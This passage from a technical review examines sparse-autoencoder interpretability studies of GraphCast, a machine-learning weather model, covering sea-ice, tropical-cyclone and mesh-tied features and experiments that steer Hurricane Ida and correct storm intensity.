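To sort the features, MacMillan and Ouellette averaged each one over the globe at every time step and calculated its power spectrum, which shows how much of its variation occurs at each period. The spectra peaked at half a day, one day, half a year and one year.

The half-day peak can come from weather that changes only once a day. Let a(t) be a feature's activity over one land area, repeating every 24 hours, and suppose a similar area on the other side of the Earth has the same cycle 12 hours later. The global total, a(t) + a(t + 12 h), then repeats every 12 hours. Similarly, if a feature is active in each hemisphere's winter, its global total has a half-yearly cycle.

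They then looked at maps of the most active features with strong daily or seasonal cycles. The table compares what they found with the inputs that Lam and colleagues list for GraphCast.

| Feature | Where and when it is active | Related GraphCast inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 342 | Very dry regions, early morning | Sunlight, position, humidity |
| 3103 | Ocean basins, early morning | Sunlight, land–sea mask |
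| 3614 | The tropical rain belt | Precipitation |
| 2359 | Especially dry parts of the ocean | Precipitation, humidity |
| 356 | Rainforests, during the local day | Sunlight, position, humidity |
| 655 | Hot deserts, moving with the seasons | Temperature near the ground |
| 1710 | Arctic sea ice | None directly |
| 1437 | Antarctic sea ice | None directly |

Most of these patterns are close to something GraphCast receives as input, so finding them in layer 8 does not show that the network computed them. Features 3614 and 2359 may be two halves of one pattern. Liu and colleagues trained a version of this autoencoder whose activations cannot be negative, so it would need separate features for unusually wet and unusually dry air even if GraphCast stored them as opposite ends of one direction.

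MacMillan and Ouellette do not report a feature for fronts, jet streams or El Niño, but this is only weak evidence that GraphCast lacks them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that features that appear in only one training run are often quite interpretable, so a single run probably misses some. Feature numbers are also specific to one run. Feature 1710 follows Arctic sea ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder, but in one of Liu and colleagues' autoencoders it is among the four features that overlap most with tropical cyclones.

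### Does GraphCast infer sea ice?

The sea-ice features are the most surprising in the catalogue, because GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette compared the two features with observed ice extents from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center and found that the features appeared to follow the Arctic and Antarctic ice through the year. The researchers suggest that GraphCast must infer the ice from other variables, but acknowledge that they have shown only correlation.

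Sea ice insulates the air from the water below, so air over ice can become much colder than air over open sea. A network that can tell the two surfaces apart should therefore forecast temperature better.

But the calendar could account for much of the match. GraphCast's inputs include cos 2πt and sin 2πt, where t is the fraction of the year that has passed. Suppose the ice extent E follows a smooth yearly curve that peaks at t₀:

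E(t) = E₀ + A cos 2π(t − t₀) = E₀ + (A cos 2πt₀) cos 2πt + (A sin 2πt₀) sin 2πt.

A constant plus a weighted sum of the two calendar inputs then gives the ice extent exactly. The timing doesn't have to be precise, because two yearly sine curves that peak two weeks apart still have a correlation of cos(2π × 14/365), or 0.97. Some of the 4,096 features will probably match that well by chance.

A feature based only on date and latitude would form a polar cap with a roughly circular edge. Sea ice reaches much further south off eastern Canada than off Norway, so a feature that followed the true ice edge would need more information.

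A sea-ice feature could rely on near-surface air temperature. Sea water freezes at about −2 °C, so a feature that fired wherever the air over the sea was much colder than that would fire mostly over ice. The physical model behind ERA5 also uses observed sea ice when it calculates air temperature, so GraphCast's temperature input already contains some information about the ice edge. GraphCast would then be inferring sea ice only in a weak sense, and "very cold air over the sea" would describe the feature just as well.

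A better test would remove the average seasonal cycle at each location from the feature, the ice and the temperature. If unusual ice still went with unusual activation when the temperature was the same, neither the time of year nor temperature alone could explain the match. Researchers could also check whether the feature's activation follows the long-term loss of Arctic ice. The calendar could not explain such a trend, because GraphCast's inputs include the time of year but not the year. Another test would be to warm the air over the ice in the input and see whether the feature stops activating. Without these tests, it is plausible that GraphCast represents sea ice, but the features could just as easily represent polar cold.

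### Finding a tropical cyclone feature

For extreme weather, MacMillan and Ouellette used labels instead of looking for patterns by eye. The labels came from a crowdsourced dataset of tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking outlined on global maps. The researchers transferred the outlines for 2019–2021 to GraphCast's mesh and trained a separate logistic probe on each feature.

The best cyclone feature, number 3243, had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single channel. Its average activity over the three years matched the labelled cyclones in all the major ocean basins. It also followed individual storms, including Typhoon Hagibis in 2019 and Hurricane Ida as it reached land in 2021. Liu and colleagues later found that the leading cyclone features in five independently trained autoencoders had F1 scores of 0.345 to 0.512.

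The way the probes were scored may exaggerate the gap between features and channels. A probe p = σ(aα + b) with positive a gives a probability above 0.5 whenever α exceeds −b/a, so it is just a threshold on α. The loss gives cyclone and non-cyclone nodes equal total weight, so this threshold tends to allow many false alarms. A sparse feature can't produce many because it is inactive at most nodes, whereas a channel has some value at every node. A channel that flagged 90% of cyclone nodes and only 1.8% of the others would still have an F1 of about 0.01. It would be fairer to compare features and channels using the threshold that maximizes F1 for each.

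Rarity matters here too. For atmospheric rivers, which cover much more of the globe, the best single channel reached 0.30.

The score also depends on the size of the dictionary. Cyclone features scored best in autoencoders with 2,048 or 4,096 features. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that larger autoencoders split the concept into narrower features, such as one for Atlantic hurricanes and another for Pacific typhoons. If three features together identified every cyclone node without false alarms, but each covered a different third of the nodes, each would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, and therefore an F1 of only 0.5.

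No feature matched blocking well, and the best F1 was 0.1. A blocking high covers a large area and lasts for days, while the autoencoder processes one node at one six-hour step, so it may be poorly suited to finding blocking. It is also possible that GraphCast has no single direction for blocking.

### What the random-network control rules out

The autoencoder trained on a randomly initialised GraphCast also produced daily and seasonal features, along with many that marked fixed regions of the globe. A daily or yearly rhythm in a feature is therefore no evidence that GraphCast learned it, and a feature that mainly marks a place, such as the rainforests, is only weak evidence.

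The trained network's maps looked more like weather, but MacMillan and Ouellette compared them by eye and used only the 20 most active features from each network. Selecting the most active features favours patterns that cover large areas, so a tropical cyclone feature would be unlikely to be among the 20 from either network.

Experiments on language models show why the control should be quantitative. Heap and colleagues fitted autoencoders to trained and randomised versions of the same models, which had from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They scored each feature by how well a second language model could explain when the feature fired. In many cases, the scores were similar for trained and randomised networks. A randomised network still preserves much of the structure in its input, and an autoencoder can find that structure.

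In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens than in the random models, where they mostly fired on one token or a few. A feature that marks a fixed region in the random GraphCast seems similar, because it also reflects a simple property of the input. This gives some support to MacMillan and Ouellette's visual impression, which could be measured, for instance, by testing how well a node's location alone predicts each feature.

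The method of randomisation also matters. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights of about the same magnitude as the trained ones resembled the trained models more closely than networks at initialisation did. A randomly initialised GraphCast may therefore be too easy a baseline to beat.

Another control keeps the trained network but randomises the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that random baselines scored nearly the same as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. MacMillan and Ouellette did not run this control.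 If one of 4,096 random directions detected cyclones about as well as feature 3243, the information would still be in GraphCast, but training the autoencoder would have contributed little to finding it.

### Features tied to the mesh

Some features in the trained GraphCast follow the pattern of its mesh and have little to do with the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call these grid-locked. They probably come from the hubs, the nodes left over from the early stages of refinement. The mesh sizes in Lam and colleagues' paper imply how many more links the hubs have than the nodes added last:

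| Stage at which the node first appears | Number of nodes | Incoming links per node |
|---|---|---|
| Original icosahedron | 12 | 35 |
| 1 | 30 | 36 |
| 2 | 120 | 30 |
| 3 | 480 | 24 |
| 4 | 1,920 | 18 |
| 5 | 7,680 | 12 |
| 6 | 30,720 | 6 |

Each node sums its incoming messages, so the total for a node with 36 links can be six times as large as for one with six. GraphCast normalises each layer's increment, but the number of links can still affect the increment's direction. Latent vectors at well-connected nodes may therefore differ from those of their neighbours regardless of the weather.

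The autoencoder has only one offset, b, for the whole globe, so it needs an always-active feature at any set of nodes whose vectors are always shifted in the same way.

MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether grid-locked features make the forecasts worse. Ideally, the same weather should develop in the same way wherever it lies on the mesh, but later models show that the mesh can produce visible patterns in a forecast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports faint honeycomb patterns, matching the processor mesh, in humidity forecasts from a model called FGN. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes similar hexagonal patterns in forecasts of hourly rain. These are different networks, so they do not show that GraphCast's grid-locked features cause visible errors.

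### The rotation test

A feature that is always active over the Amazon might be tied to the rainforest or to the mesh nodes that happen to be there. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, separated these possibilities with the same layer-8 autoencoder. They rotated the input weather around the Earth's axis, so that every weather system moved to a new longitude while the mesh stayed where it was. For each feature f, they then calculated

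s_f = corr(rotated, stays) − corr(rotated, follows).

The first correlation compares the feature's new activations with its old ones at the same nodes. The second compares them with the old activations rotated by the same angle as the weather. A feature with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which means it stayed with the mesh. A cyclone feature should move with the storms and have a negative score. A feature that depends only on latitude looks the same after any rotation, so both correlations are high and its score is close to zero.

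Gu and Last used rotations of 45°, 90°, 135°, 180° and 270° and called a feature grid-locked if it scored at least 0.5 at every rotation. Six features did. The test shows that these features stay at fixed nodes, but the number of links may not be the reason. GraphCast also gives each mesh node its longitude as an input, and a feature that responded to longitude would stay in place too.

### Removing a grid-locked feature

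Gu and Last then set one grid-locked feature to zero at every step of six 48-hour forecasts from different times in 2020. The average error in 500 hPa height rose by 1.50 m, or 19%, which implies an increase from about 8 m to 9.5 m. Removing a land-tied feature covering a similar area made almost no difference. Removing a feature associated with vorticity changed the global error little but had a strong effect near storms.

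Many other grid-locked features had smaller effects than this one, especially those active at fewer nodes, and the effects also varied between weather variables. Still, the result shows that GraphCast's forecast can depend heavily on a feature that a meteorologist would not recognise and that a catalogue of only weather-like features would omit.

Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features may help local information spread around the globe, since the mesh carries information between regions. A preliminary test did not support this. Removing one of the grid-locked features had a negligible effect on how the forecast changed when they strengthened the vorticity feature.

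There is a simpler explanation. A grid-locked feature's activation at a node can be written as

α(t) = ᾱ + α′(t),

where ᾱ is its average over time and α′ is the part that changes with the weather. For a feature that fires at the same nodes whatever the weather, ᾱ may be nearly all of it. The later layers received this constant throughout GraphCast's training, so removing it gives them a latent state unlike any they have processed before. The forecast could then deteriorate even if the feature carried no information about the weather.

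Gu and Last partly addressed this by pairing each grid-locked feature with an ordinary one that covered a similar area and had similar mesh connections. But they did not match the pairs by how much removing each feature changed the latent vectors, and removing a feature with larger activations would disturb the forecast more. Setting the feature to its average at each node, instead of zero, would keep ᾱ and remove only α′. If the 19% increase then disappeared, the feature would be a fixed correction for the shape of the mesh, but if much of it remained, GraphCast would be using the feature to carry information about the weather.

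## The tropical cyclone feature: what it represents and what it causes

Feature 3243 in MacMillan and Ouellette's sparse autoencoder overlaps with labelled tropical cyclones. That overlap doesn't show whether GraphCast uses the feature to forecast a storm, or whether the feature represents anything more than strong rotation.

### Steering Hurricane Ida

To test whether the forecast depends on the feature, MacMillan and Ouellette started GraphCast from the weather at 12:00 UTC on 28 August 2021, when Ida was about to intensify rapidly into a Category 4 hurricane. They ran the model for 40 six-hour steps, or ten days. At every step, they multiplied the activation of feature 3243 in layer 8 by 1 + γ and left the other features unchanged. They used γ = −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, where 0 gives the ordinary forecast.

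The higher γ was, the stronger the storm's maximum winds and the lower its central pressure. Negative values gave a weaker storm. Ida kept roughly its usual path and died out over land at every setting except the highest, γ = 0.5, where it grew without limit and became unphysical. The other tropical cyclones that MacMillan and Ouellette tried responded similarly, but Ida is the only one they describe in detail.

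The effect of a 5% change compounds over the 40 forecast steps. Each step's output is the next step's input, so a slightly stronger storm activates the feature more, and the next multiplication then adds more. As a rough model, suppose each step strengthens the storm by a tenth of γ. With γ = 0.05, the storm ends up 1.005⁴⁰ = 1.22 times as strong. With γ = 0.5, the factor is 1.05⁴⁰, or about 7. This feedback could explain why a tenfold increase in γ turned an orderly response into a runaway one.

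The experiment shows that the forecast intensity responds to this direction in latent space. It doesn't show that GraphCast needs the feature, because the strongest suppression only halved the feature's activation. MacMillan and Ouellette also report no comparison with changes of the same size in random directions.

### Do the altered storms obey physical laws?

MacMillan and Ouellette checked whether the steered forecasts still made physical sense. The first check was mass continuity,

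∇·v + ∂ω/∂p = 0,

where v is the horizontal wind, p is pressure, and ω is vertical motion, measured as the rate at which rising or sinking air changes pressure. Where air flows together near the surface, it has to rise. GraphCast predicts both v and ω, so its forecasts can break this rule.

The second was hydrostatic balance, in which the weight of the air balances the upward push of pressure. For a layer between pressures p₁ (bottom) and p₂ (top), it gives

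T̄ = g ΔZ / [R ln(p₁/p₂)],

where T̄ is the layer's average temperature (with a small correction for moisture), ΔZ its thickness, g gravity and R the gas constant for dry air. A layer from 500 to 450 hPa that is 801 m thick must average 260 K, and if it warms by 1 K it must thicken by about 3 m. This relation connects a hurricane's warm core to its low surface pressure, so a forecast that deepened the low without warming the core would fail the test.

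Both laws largely held in the steered forecasts of Ida. Some mismatch is normal, since ERA5 itself departs from hydrostatic balance by about 0.1 K at 500 hPa. Air accelerating upwards near a hurricane should depart from it further. But MacMillan and Ouellette averaged the error over an area, which can hide a larger error in the core. An error of 1 K confined to 1% of the area gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.1 K.

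The third check concerns hurricanes more directly. Air around the eye moves in a tight circle, so geostrophic balance needs an extra term for the centrifugal force. The result is gradient-wind balance,

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f v,

where Z is now the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the wind around it and f the Coriolis parameter. MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind that the pressure field implied and compared it with the wind that GraphCast predicted. For intermediate values of γ, the two agreed closely.

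The v² term makes the relation nonlinear, which makes this test harder to pass. At 27° N and 100 km from the eye, a wind of 30 m/s requires a pressure surface that slopes by 1.1 m per km, and a wind of 40 m/s requires 1.9 m per km. A wind one-third faster therefore requires a slope 70% steeper. If steering had multiplied both the wind and the slope by 4/3, the new slope would have supported a wind of only about 35 m/s rather than 40. For a storm 5% stronger, the mismatch would be 0.7 m/s, which would be hard to see on a graph. The check is therefore most informative for the values of γ that changed Ida substantially without breaking it.

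Ordinary forecasts from other networks often fail this test. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024), Sun and colleagues found that Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfy gradient-wind balance at all distances from the centre, while FourCastNet's forecasts of them violate it near the centre. In *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones* (2025), Weng and Gori found that storms from Pangu-Weather and Aurora satisfy the balance less often than those in ERA5. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), a case study of Typhoon Khanun, found that Pangu-Weather roughly kept the hydrostatic relation between height and temperature but reproduced the relation between height and wind poorly. The wind check thus seems harder for networks to pass than the hydrostatic one, which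 makes the result for Ida more interesting.

Even a good forecast need not satisfy the balance exactly. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* notes that the balance assumes a steady, nearly stationary storm, and therefore compares a forecast's deviations from it with those in analyses of the real weather. Ida was intensifying quickly, so the fairest comparison is with the deviations in ERA5 and in the unsteered forecast at the same hour.

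### A concept of a cyclone, or repair by later layers?

MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether the balance comes from feature 3243 or from the eight layers after it. In language models, later components sometimes compensate when a researcher disturbs an earlier one, which is called self-repair.

The storms stayed stronger or weaker, so self-repair did not fully cancel the intervention. The later layers kept the new intensity and produced winds and pressures to match. We would expect this if the feature controlled intensity and the relation between wind and pressure were stored elsewhere in the network.

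A newer model learned such a relation without being trained on it directly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined cyclones forecast by FGN, whose training scores each variable at each location separately and so never directly rewards the right combination of wind and pressure. After removing differences in the overall ranges of wind and pressure, they found that the two still varied together in FGN's cyclones as they do in ECMWF's analyses. Such networks may tend to produce a balanced storm, whatever made it stronger.

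Sun and colleagues trained one version of FourCastNet on all storms and another on data without strong cyclones. The first forecast Category 5 storms far better, but its winds and pressures were no closer to gradient-wind balance. Passing a balance check is therefore a doubtful measure of how much a network has learned about hurricanes.

The repeated steps also make the Ida result harder to interpret. After the first six hours, the altered storm is part of GraphCast's input, and the network processes it like any other storm of that strength. This ordinary processing could account for most of the balance on day 3. Changing the feature in a single step and checking the fields six hours later would test the direct effect. The evidence for that effect would be stronger if random changes of the same size produced less balanced storms.

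MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that steering could generate unlikely but physically plausible storms without a large ensemble. This may work for moderate changes, but the runaway at γ = 0.5 and FourCastNet's failure to forecast storms stronger than those in its training data are reasons to doubt that it would work for the most extreme storms.

### One storm, several features

Liu and colleagues studied how GraphCast's latent states represent different properties of the same storm. They used 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, which gave 2,115 six-hourly time steps with at least one cyclone. They took each storm's centre and the radius within which winds reach 34 knots (about 17 m/s) from IBTrACS, an archive of observed storms.

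They compared every feature with three storm properties. For position, they calculated F1 between the nodes where the feature was active and the nodes inside the wind radius. For pressure structure, they correlated the ranks of the feature's activations with those of the pressure deficit (how far the pressure lay below normal for the season) in and around the storm. For intensity, they took the feature's highest activation inside the storm and the storm's largest pressure deficit, rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted the deficit from the activation.

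In their main layer-8 autoencoder, feature 613 matched storm position best, with a median F1 of 0.512. Its median correlation with pressure structure was 0.644. The median intensity difference was 0.180, so the feature was usually somewhat stronger, relative to its own range, than the storm was. This feature is unrelated to unit 613 in MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder.

The score of 0.512 doesn't mean that feature 613 is a better detector than feature 3243 with its 0.48. MacMillan and Ouellette used different labels and a trained threshold, and they scored nodes from all dates together. Liu and colleagues counted any activation above zero and took the median of the scores at separate times. The choice of average alone can matter a good deal, as three time steps show:

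| Time step | Cyclone nodes | Active nodes | Nodes in common | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| All together | 64 | 120 | 35 | 0.38 |

The median is 0.50, but pooling the nodes gives 0.38, because the many false alarms at the third step count in full.

Feature 613 matched Hurricane Dorian (2019) less well early and late in the storm's life. While Dorian was forming, the feature was weak and covered only part of it. By 18:00 UTC on 1 September, when the storm was well organised, F1 had risen to 0.846 and the correlation with pressure structure to 0.794. Near the end, the activation faded although the archive still listed a cyclone. The feature seems to follow organised, mature cyclones better than it follows all the storms that forecasters name. A low median F1 may therefore partly reflect a narrower definition of a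 cyclone, not only errors.

### How widely the information is spread

The next three features for position had median F1 scores of 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. To express how evenly a property is spread, Liu and colleagues divided each feature's score by the total to get a share pᵢ, then calculated an effective number of features,

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

The effective number of features, N, is 1 if one feature has the whole score and 4 if four share it equally. The four leading scores add up to 1.055, and their shares of 0.49, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.15 give N = 3.1. Over the whole dictionary, N was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. The overlap between position and pressure structure was more concentrated, with N = 4.4.

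The figure for intensity probably overstates how many features track storm intensity. Liu and colleagues credited a feature when its activation was closer to the rescaled intensity than that of a silent feature, which is zero. Suppose four storms have intensities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a feature's activation is 0.25 for all of them. Its median error is 0.1, compared with 0.25 for a silent feature, so it scores well even though it doesn't distinguish weak storms from strong ones. A correlation over time would be a stricter measure.

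The top four features also respond to different parts of a storm. Features 613 and 881 were strongest where the pressure was lowest, while features 1710 and 1290 correlated negatively with the pressure deficit. All four were active around Dorian and another storm, Juliette, on 1 September, but their patterns differed in position and extent.

Retraining the autoencoder changed which features scored highest. Across the five runs, the top feature's score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. The run that produced feature 613 had both the highest score and the largest lead. In the run with the smallest lead, calling either of the top two features "the" tropical cyclone feature would be arbitrary.

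The general arrangement recurred across runs. Among the top four features in every run, the scores for position were spread over 3.1 to 3.9 effective features, while those for pressure structure were sometimes concentrated in one and sometimes spread over nearly three. Liu and colleagues chose to examine four features after looking at the first run, so these numbers depend partly on that choice. They also acknowledge that the overlap may come from the storms themselves. A cyclone's pressure is lowest near its centre, so any feature that peaks there will match both position and pressure structure.

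These results suggest another explanation for the runaway in Ida. In a real storm, several cyclone-related features rise and fall together, but MacMillan and Ouellette raised one and held the rest at their existing values. At γ = 0.5, this may have created a combination of feature values that GraphCast had never processed.

### From the present storm to the next one

Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers and picked the feature in each that best matched the cyclone's current position. They then compared the same activations with its position six hours later.

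Up to layer 7, the features matched the storm's later position no better than its present one. From layer 8 onwards, they matched the later position better, and from layer 9 they also matched the later pressure structure better. This shift is more convincing because the selection favoured features that matched the present storm. The shift also agrees with the forecasts that Beylich and colleagues decoded from intermediate layers, which improved gradually through the processor.

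A cyclone moving at 5 m/s travels 108 km in six hours, roughly the spacing between GraphCast's mesh nodes, so a typical shift is only about one node. GraphCast also receives the weather from six hours earlier, and simple extrapolation of the storm's recent movement would predict much of the shift. Still, the change with depth indicates that the processor updates the storm's position across its layers, since a feature that merely copied the input would match the storm's present position at every layer.

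Layer 8, where MacMillan and Ouellette intervened, lies at this transition. Their cyclone feature may therefore represent a storm that GraphCast has already partly moved forward in time. Liu and colleagues did not test whether GraphCast relies on these features.

### Convection and rotation

Gu and Last intervened on features related to the processes that drive a hurricane. They used MacMillan and Ouellette's layer-8 autoencoder, so the feature numbers refer to the same features in both papers. To label a feature, they found the ERA5 quantity that was most unusual wherever the feature was active. Feature 2401 coincided with rising air, which they took as a sign of convection, and feature 3316 with low-level vorticity.

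Gu and Last assigned the labels statistically, so some could be chance matches. To check for these, they rotated the features' maps to different longitudes, which keeps the maps' shape but breaks any link with the weather. Their procedure still labeled 2.7% of the features, which would be about 110 of 4,096, so a label by itself is modest evidence of a real link.

They intervened in seven rapidly intensifying storms, from Wilma in 2005 to Ida in 2021, and ran each forecast for 96 hours. Instead of multiplying the whole activation, as MacMillan and Ouellette did, they changed only the part above its usual level:

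α′ = α + (s − 1) max(α − α_normal, 0).

Here α is the feature's activation, α_normal is its typical value at the same place and time of year without a storm, and s is the scaling factor. If α is 5 and α_normal is 2, the storm's contribution is 3, and s = 2.5 gives 5 + 1.5 × 3 = 9.5. Setting s = 0 removes the storm's contribution and leaves 2. At a node where α is 1, below α_normal, nothing changes. Multiplying the whole activation by 2.5 would give 12.5 at the first node and 2.5 at the second, also strengthening background activity unrelated to the storm.

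At every step, Gu and Last applied the change within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position. This circle stayed in place, so a storm moving steadily at 5 m/s would leave it after about 83 hours.

Setting s = 0 reduced the storms' deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. The median reduction was less than 0.1 hPa for control features that were active about as often worldwide.

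That comparison is weaker than it looks because the control features had only about 2% of the convection group's activation inside the storms, so the intervention removed almost nothing. The result shows only that a feature must be active in the storm to affect it. A better control would be to make equally large changes in random directions, but Gu and Last did this only for a group of three convection features, not for single features.

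They also tested how the cyclone feature, 3243, responded to changes in other features. In forecasts of Ida, they doubled the storm-related activation of either three convection features or three vorticity features. After 48 hours, the total activation of feature 3243 around the Gulf and the Caribbean had risen from about 115 to 163 with the convection group and to 190 with the vorticity group. The total was 213 when GraphCast received the true ERA5 weather at every step.

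All these features are in layer 8, so one can affect another only by changing the predicted weather, which becomes input to the next step. A stronger storm would activate feature 3243 however it became stronger, so this result does not show a circuit in which convection and vorticity feed into a cyclone concept.

MacMillan and Ouellette worry that feature 3243 might be a simple vorticity detector. Amplifying a feature associated with vorticity also strengthens storms, so Ida's orderly response is not enough to determine whether feature 3243 represents cyclones or only vorticity. One test would be to compare storms and non-storms with the same vorticity and see whether the feature still responds more to the storms.

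### Can steering correct a forecast?

GraphCast usually underestimates the strength of rapidly intensifying storms, so Gu and Last tested whether amplifying the convection feature or the vorticity feature would reduce the error. They measured the error as the root-mean-square difference between the storm's lowest pressure in the forecast and in ERA5 while the storm was intensifying. With the best scaling factor for each storm, the median reduction was 51% for the convection feature and 42% for the vorticity feature.

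Those best factors are only known afterwards, but a forecaster would have to choose one before the storm developed. For convection, the best factors ranged from 1.25 for Haiyan to 3 for Michael, Goni and Wilma. A factor of 3 cut Michael's error by 75% but made Haiyan's more than five times as large.

Gu and Last therefore repeated the comparison with a leave-one-out test, choosing the factor for each storm from the other six. They also tried plain bias correction, which changes nothing inside GraphCast. For each lead time, they averaged the difference between ERA5 and the forecast across the other six storms, then added that average to the predicted pressure.

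| Storm | Unmodified error (hPa) | Convection, best factor | Convection, leave-one-out | Vorticity, leave-one-out | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
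| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

When the factor for each storm was chosen using only the other storms, the convection feature increased the median error from 6.4 hPa in the unmodified forecast to 7.4 hPa. For the vorticity feature, six of the seven storms had their lowest error at a factor of 3, and this leave-one-out test chose 3 every time, so the 42% improvement remained. But 3 was the largest factor tested, and the best value may be higher.

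Bias correction had the lowest median error, 2.3 hPa, and did best in four storms, with the vorticity feature best in the other three. The correction is far simpler, but it changes only one reported number, whereas steering changes the whole predicted storm, including its winds, and every later step starts from that changed prediction. Gu and Last scored only the pressure, so it is unknown whether the winds also improve.

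Both methods had an advantage in this test because all seven storms were known to intensify rapidly, and strengthening every storm will usually help in such a sample. In ordinary use, the same setting might produce a false alarm for a weak storm, so a fair trial would have to include storms that never intensified.

In a smaller experiment that avoided some of the tuning, Gu and Last doubled the storm-related activation of the convection group in five Southern Hemisphere storms. The error fell by 70% in Marcus, 38% in Veronica, 30% in Fantala and 5% in Harold, but rose by 9% in Winston. They did not run this test for vorticity, where it would be especially informative because cyclones rotate clockwise south of the equator. A feature for cyclones in general should respond there too, while one for anticlockwise rotation should not.

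Gu and Last also calculated how GraphCast's layer-8 state differed when the model received ERA5 at every step, then added the average difference from the other six storms to each storm's forecast. This reduced the pressure error in five of the seven storms. Using each storm's own difference should have worked better, since it contains information about how that storm actually developed, but it reduced the error in only four. They call the test inconclusive. A lower pressure error doesn't prove that the latent state has moved closer to the right one.

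### Storms that are too weak in the training data

All of these errors are measured against ERA5, in which the storms are too weak. For the seven storms in the test, Gu and Last report that ERA5's lowest pressure was more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. Reducing GraphCast's error from 6.4 to 2.4 hPa therefore brings the forecast only slightly closer to the real storm, and a setting that seems to make a hurricane too deep compared with ERA5 may be more accurate.

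GraphCast's storms are too weak for at least two reasons. One is that training on squared error smooths the forecast, which weakens a storm's winds when its position is uncertain. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) retrained GraphCast with a different loss function to reduce the smoothing. Five days ahead, the original and retrained versions both put Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak.

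Blurring explains only part of why storms are too weak in AI forecasts. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) simulated the effect of typical position errors on an idealised storm and found that the idealised storm weakened more slowly than storms in the AI forecasts. *Evaluating global machine learning models for tropical cyclone dynamics and thermodynamics* (Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2025) attributes part of the weakness to bias in the training data. ERA5 underestimates strong hurricanes, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would too.

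Better data may not quickly fix the problem. Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN and a version of GenCast after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger cyclones than ERA5. Both models still underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, and the cyclone intensities they forecast stayed close to those in ERA5.

In *Guiding the Forecast*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) looked for latent features in Aurora associated with wind speed, then steered the model by shifting its internal state to strengthen the wind. They compared the resulting forecasts with observed storms in IBTrACS rather than with reanalysis. They report significantly smaller wind errors with no loss of track accuracy, but their conference abstract includes no numbers and no comparison of steering with bias correction.

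## Atmospheric rivers inside GraphCast

Atmospheric rivers are a useful second test, after tropical cyclones, of whether sparse autoencoders can find weather systems inside GraphCast. A feature that follows a tropical cyclone only has to mark a compact patch of the model's mesh around the storm's centre, whereas an atmospheric river is a narrow band that can stretch for thousands of kilometres, usually along the cold front of an extratropical cyclone.

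Atmospheric rivers may also be hard for the network itself to model. Moisture and wind change sharply across these thin bands, and *Atmospheric Rivers in Machine Learning Weather Models* suggests that the loss functions used in training may not represent such changes well.

### Integrated vapour transport

The usual measure of a river's strength is integrated vapour transport (IVT), which combines moisture and wind. *Understanding the Evolution of Global Atmospheric Rivers with Vapor Kinetic Energy Framework* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to

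IVT = √[ (1/g ∫ q u dp)² + (1/g ∫ q v dp)² ],

where q is the specific humidity (the mass of water vapour per unit mass of air), u and v are the eastward and northward winds, g is gravity and p is pressure. The integrals cover the air between the surface and the 200 hPa level, above which there is almost no moisture.

If the lowest 300 hPa of the atmosphere holds 10 g of vapour per kilogram of air and moves east at 20 m/s, and the air above is dry, the integrated vapour transport (IVT) is 0.01 × 20 × 30,000 / 9.8, or about 610 kg per metre per second. A band 400 km wide then carries about 245,000 tonnes of water per second. *Can data-driven weather models accurately forecast atmospheric rivers?* (Lopez-Marti, Olivetti and colleagues, 2025) compares the flow of a typical atmospheric river to that of the Amazon.

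GraphCast neither receives nor predicts integrated vapor transport (IVT). Lam and colleagues calculated it afterwards from the predicted wind and humidity. A feature inside GraphCast that tracks IVT would therefore represent a combination of its variables that the network was not trained to output.

### Where a river ends

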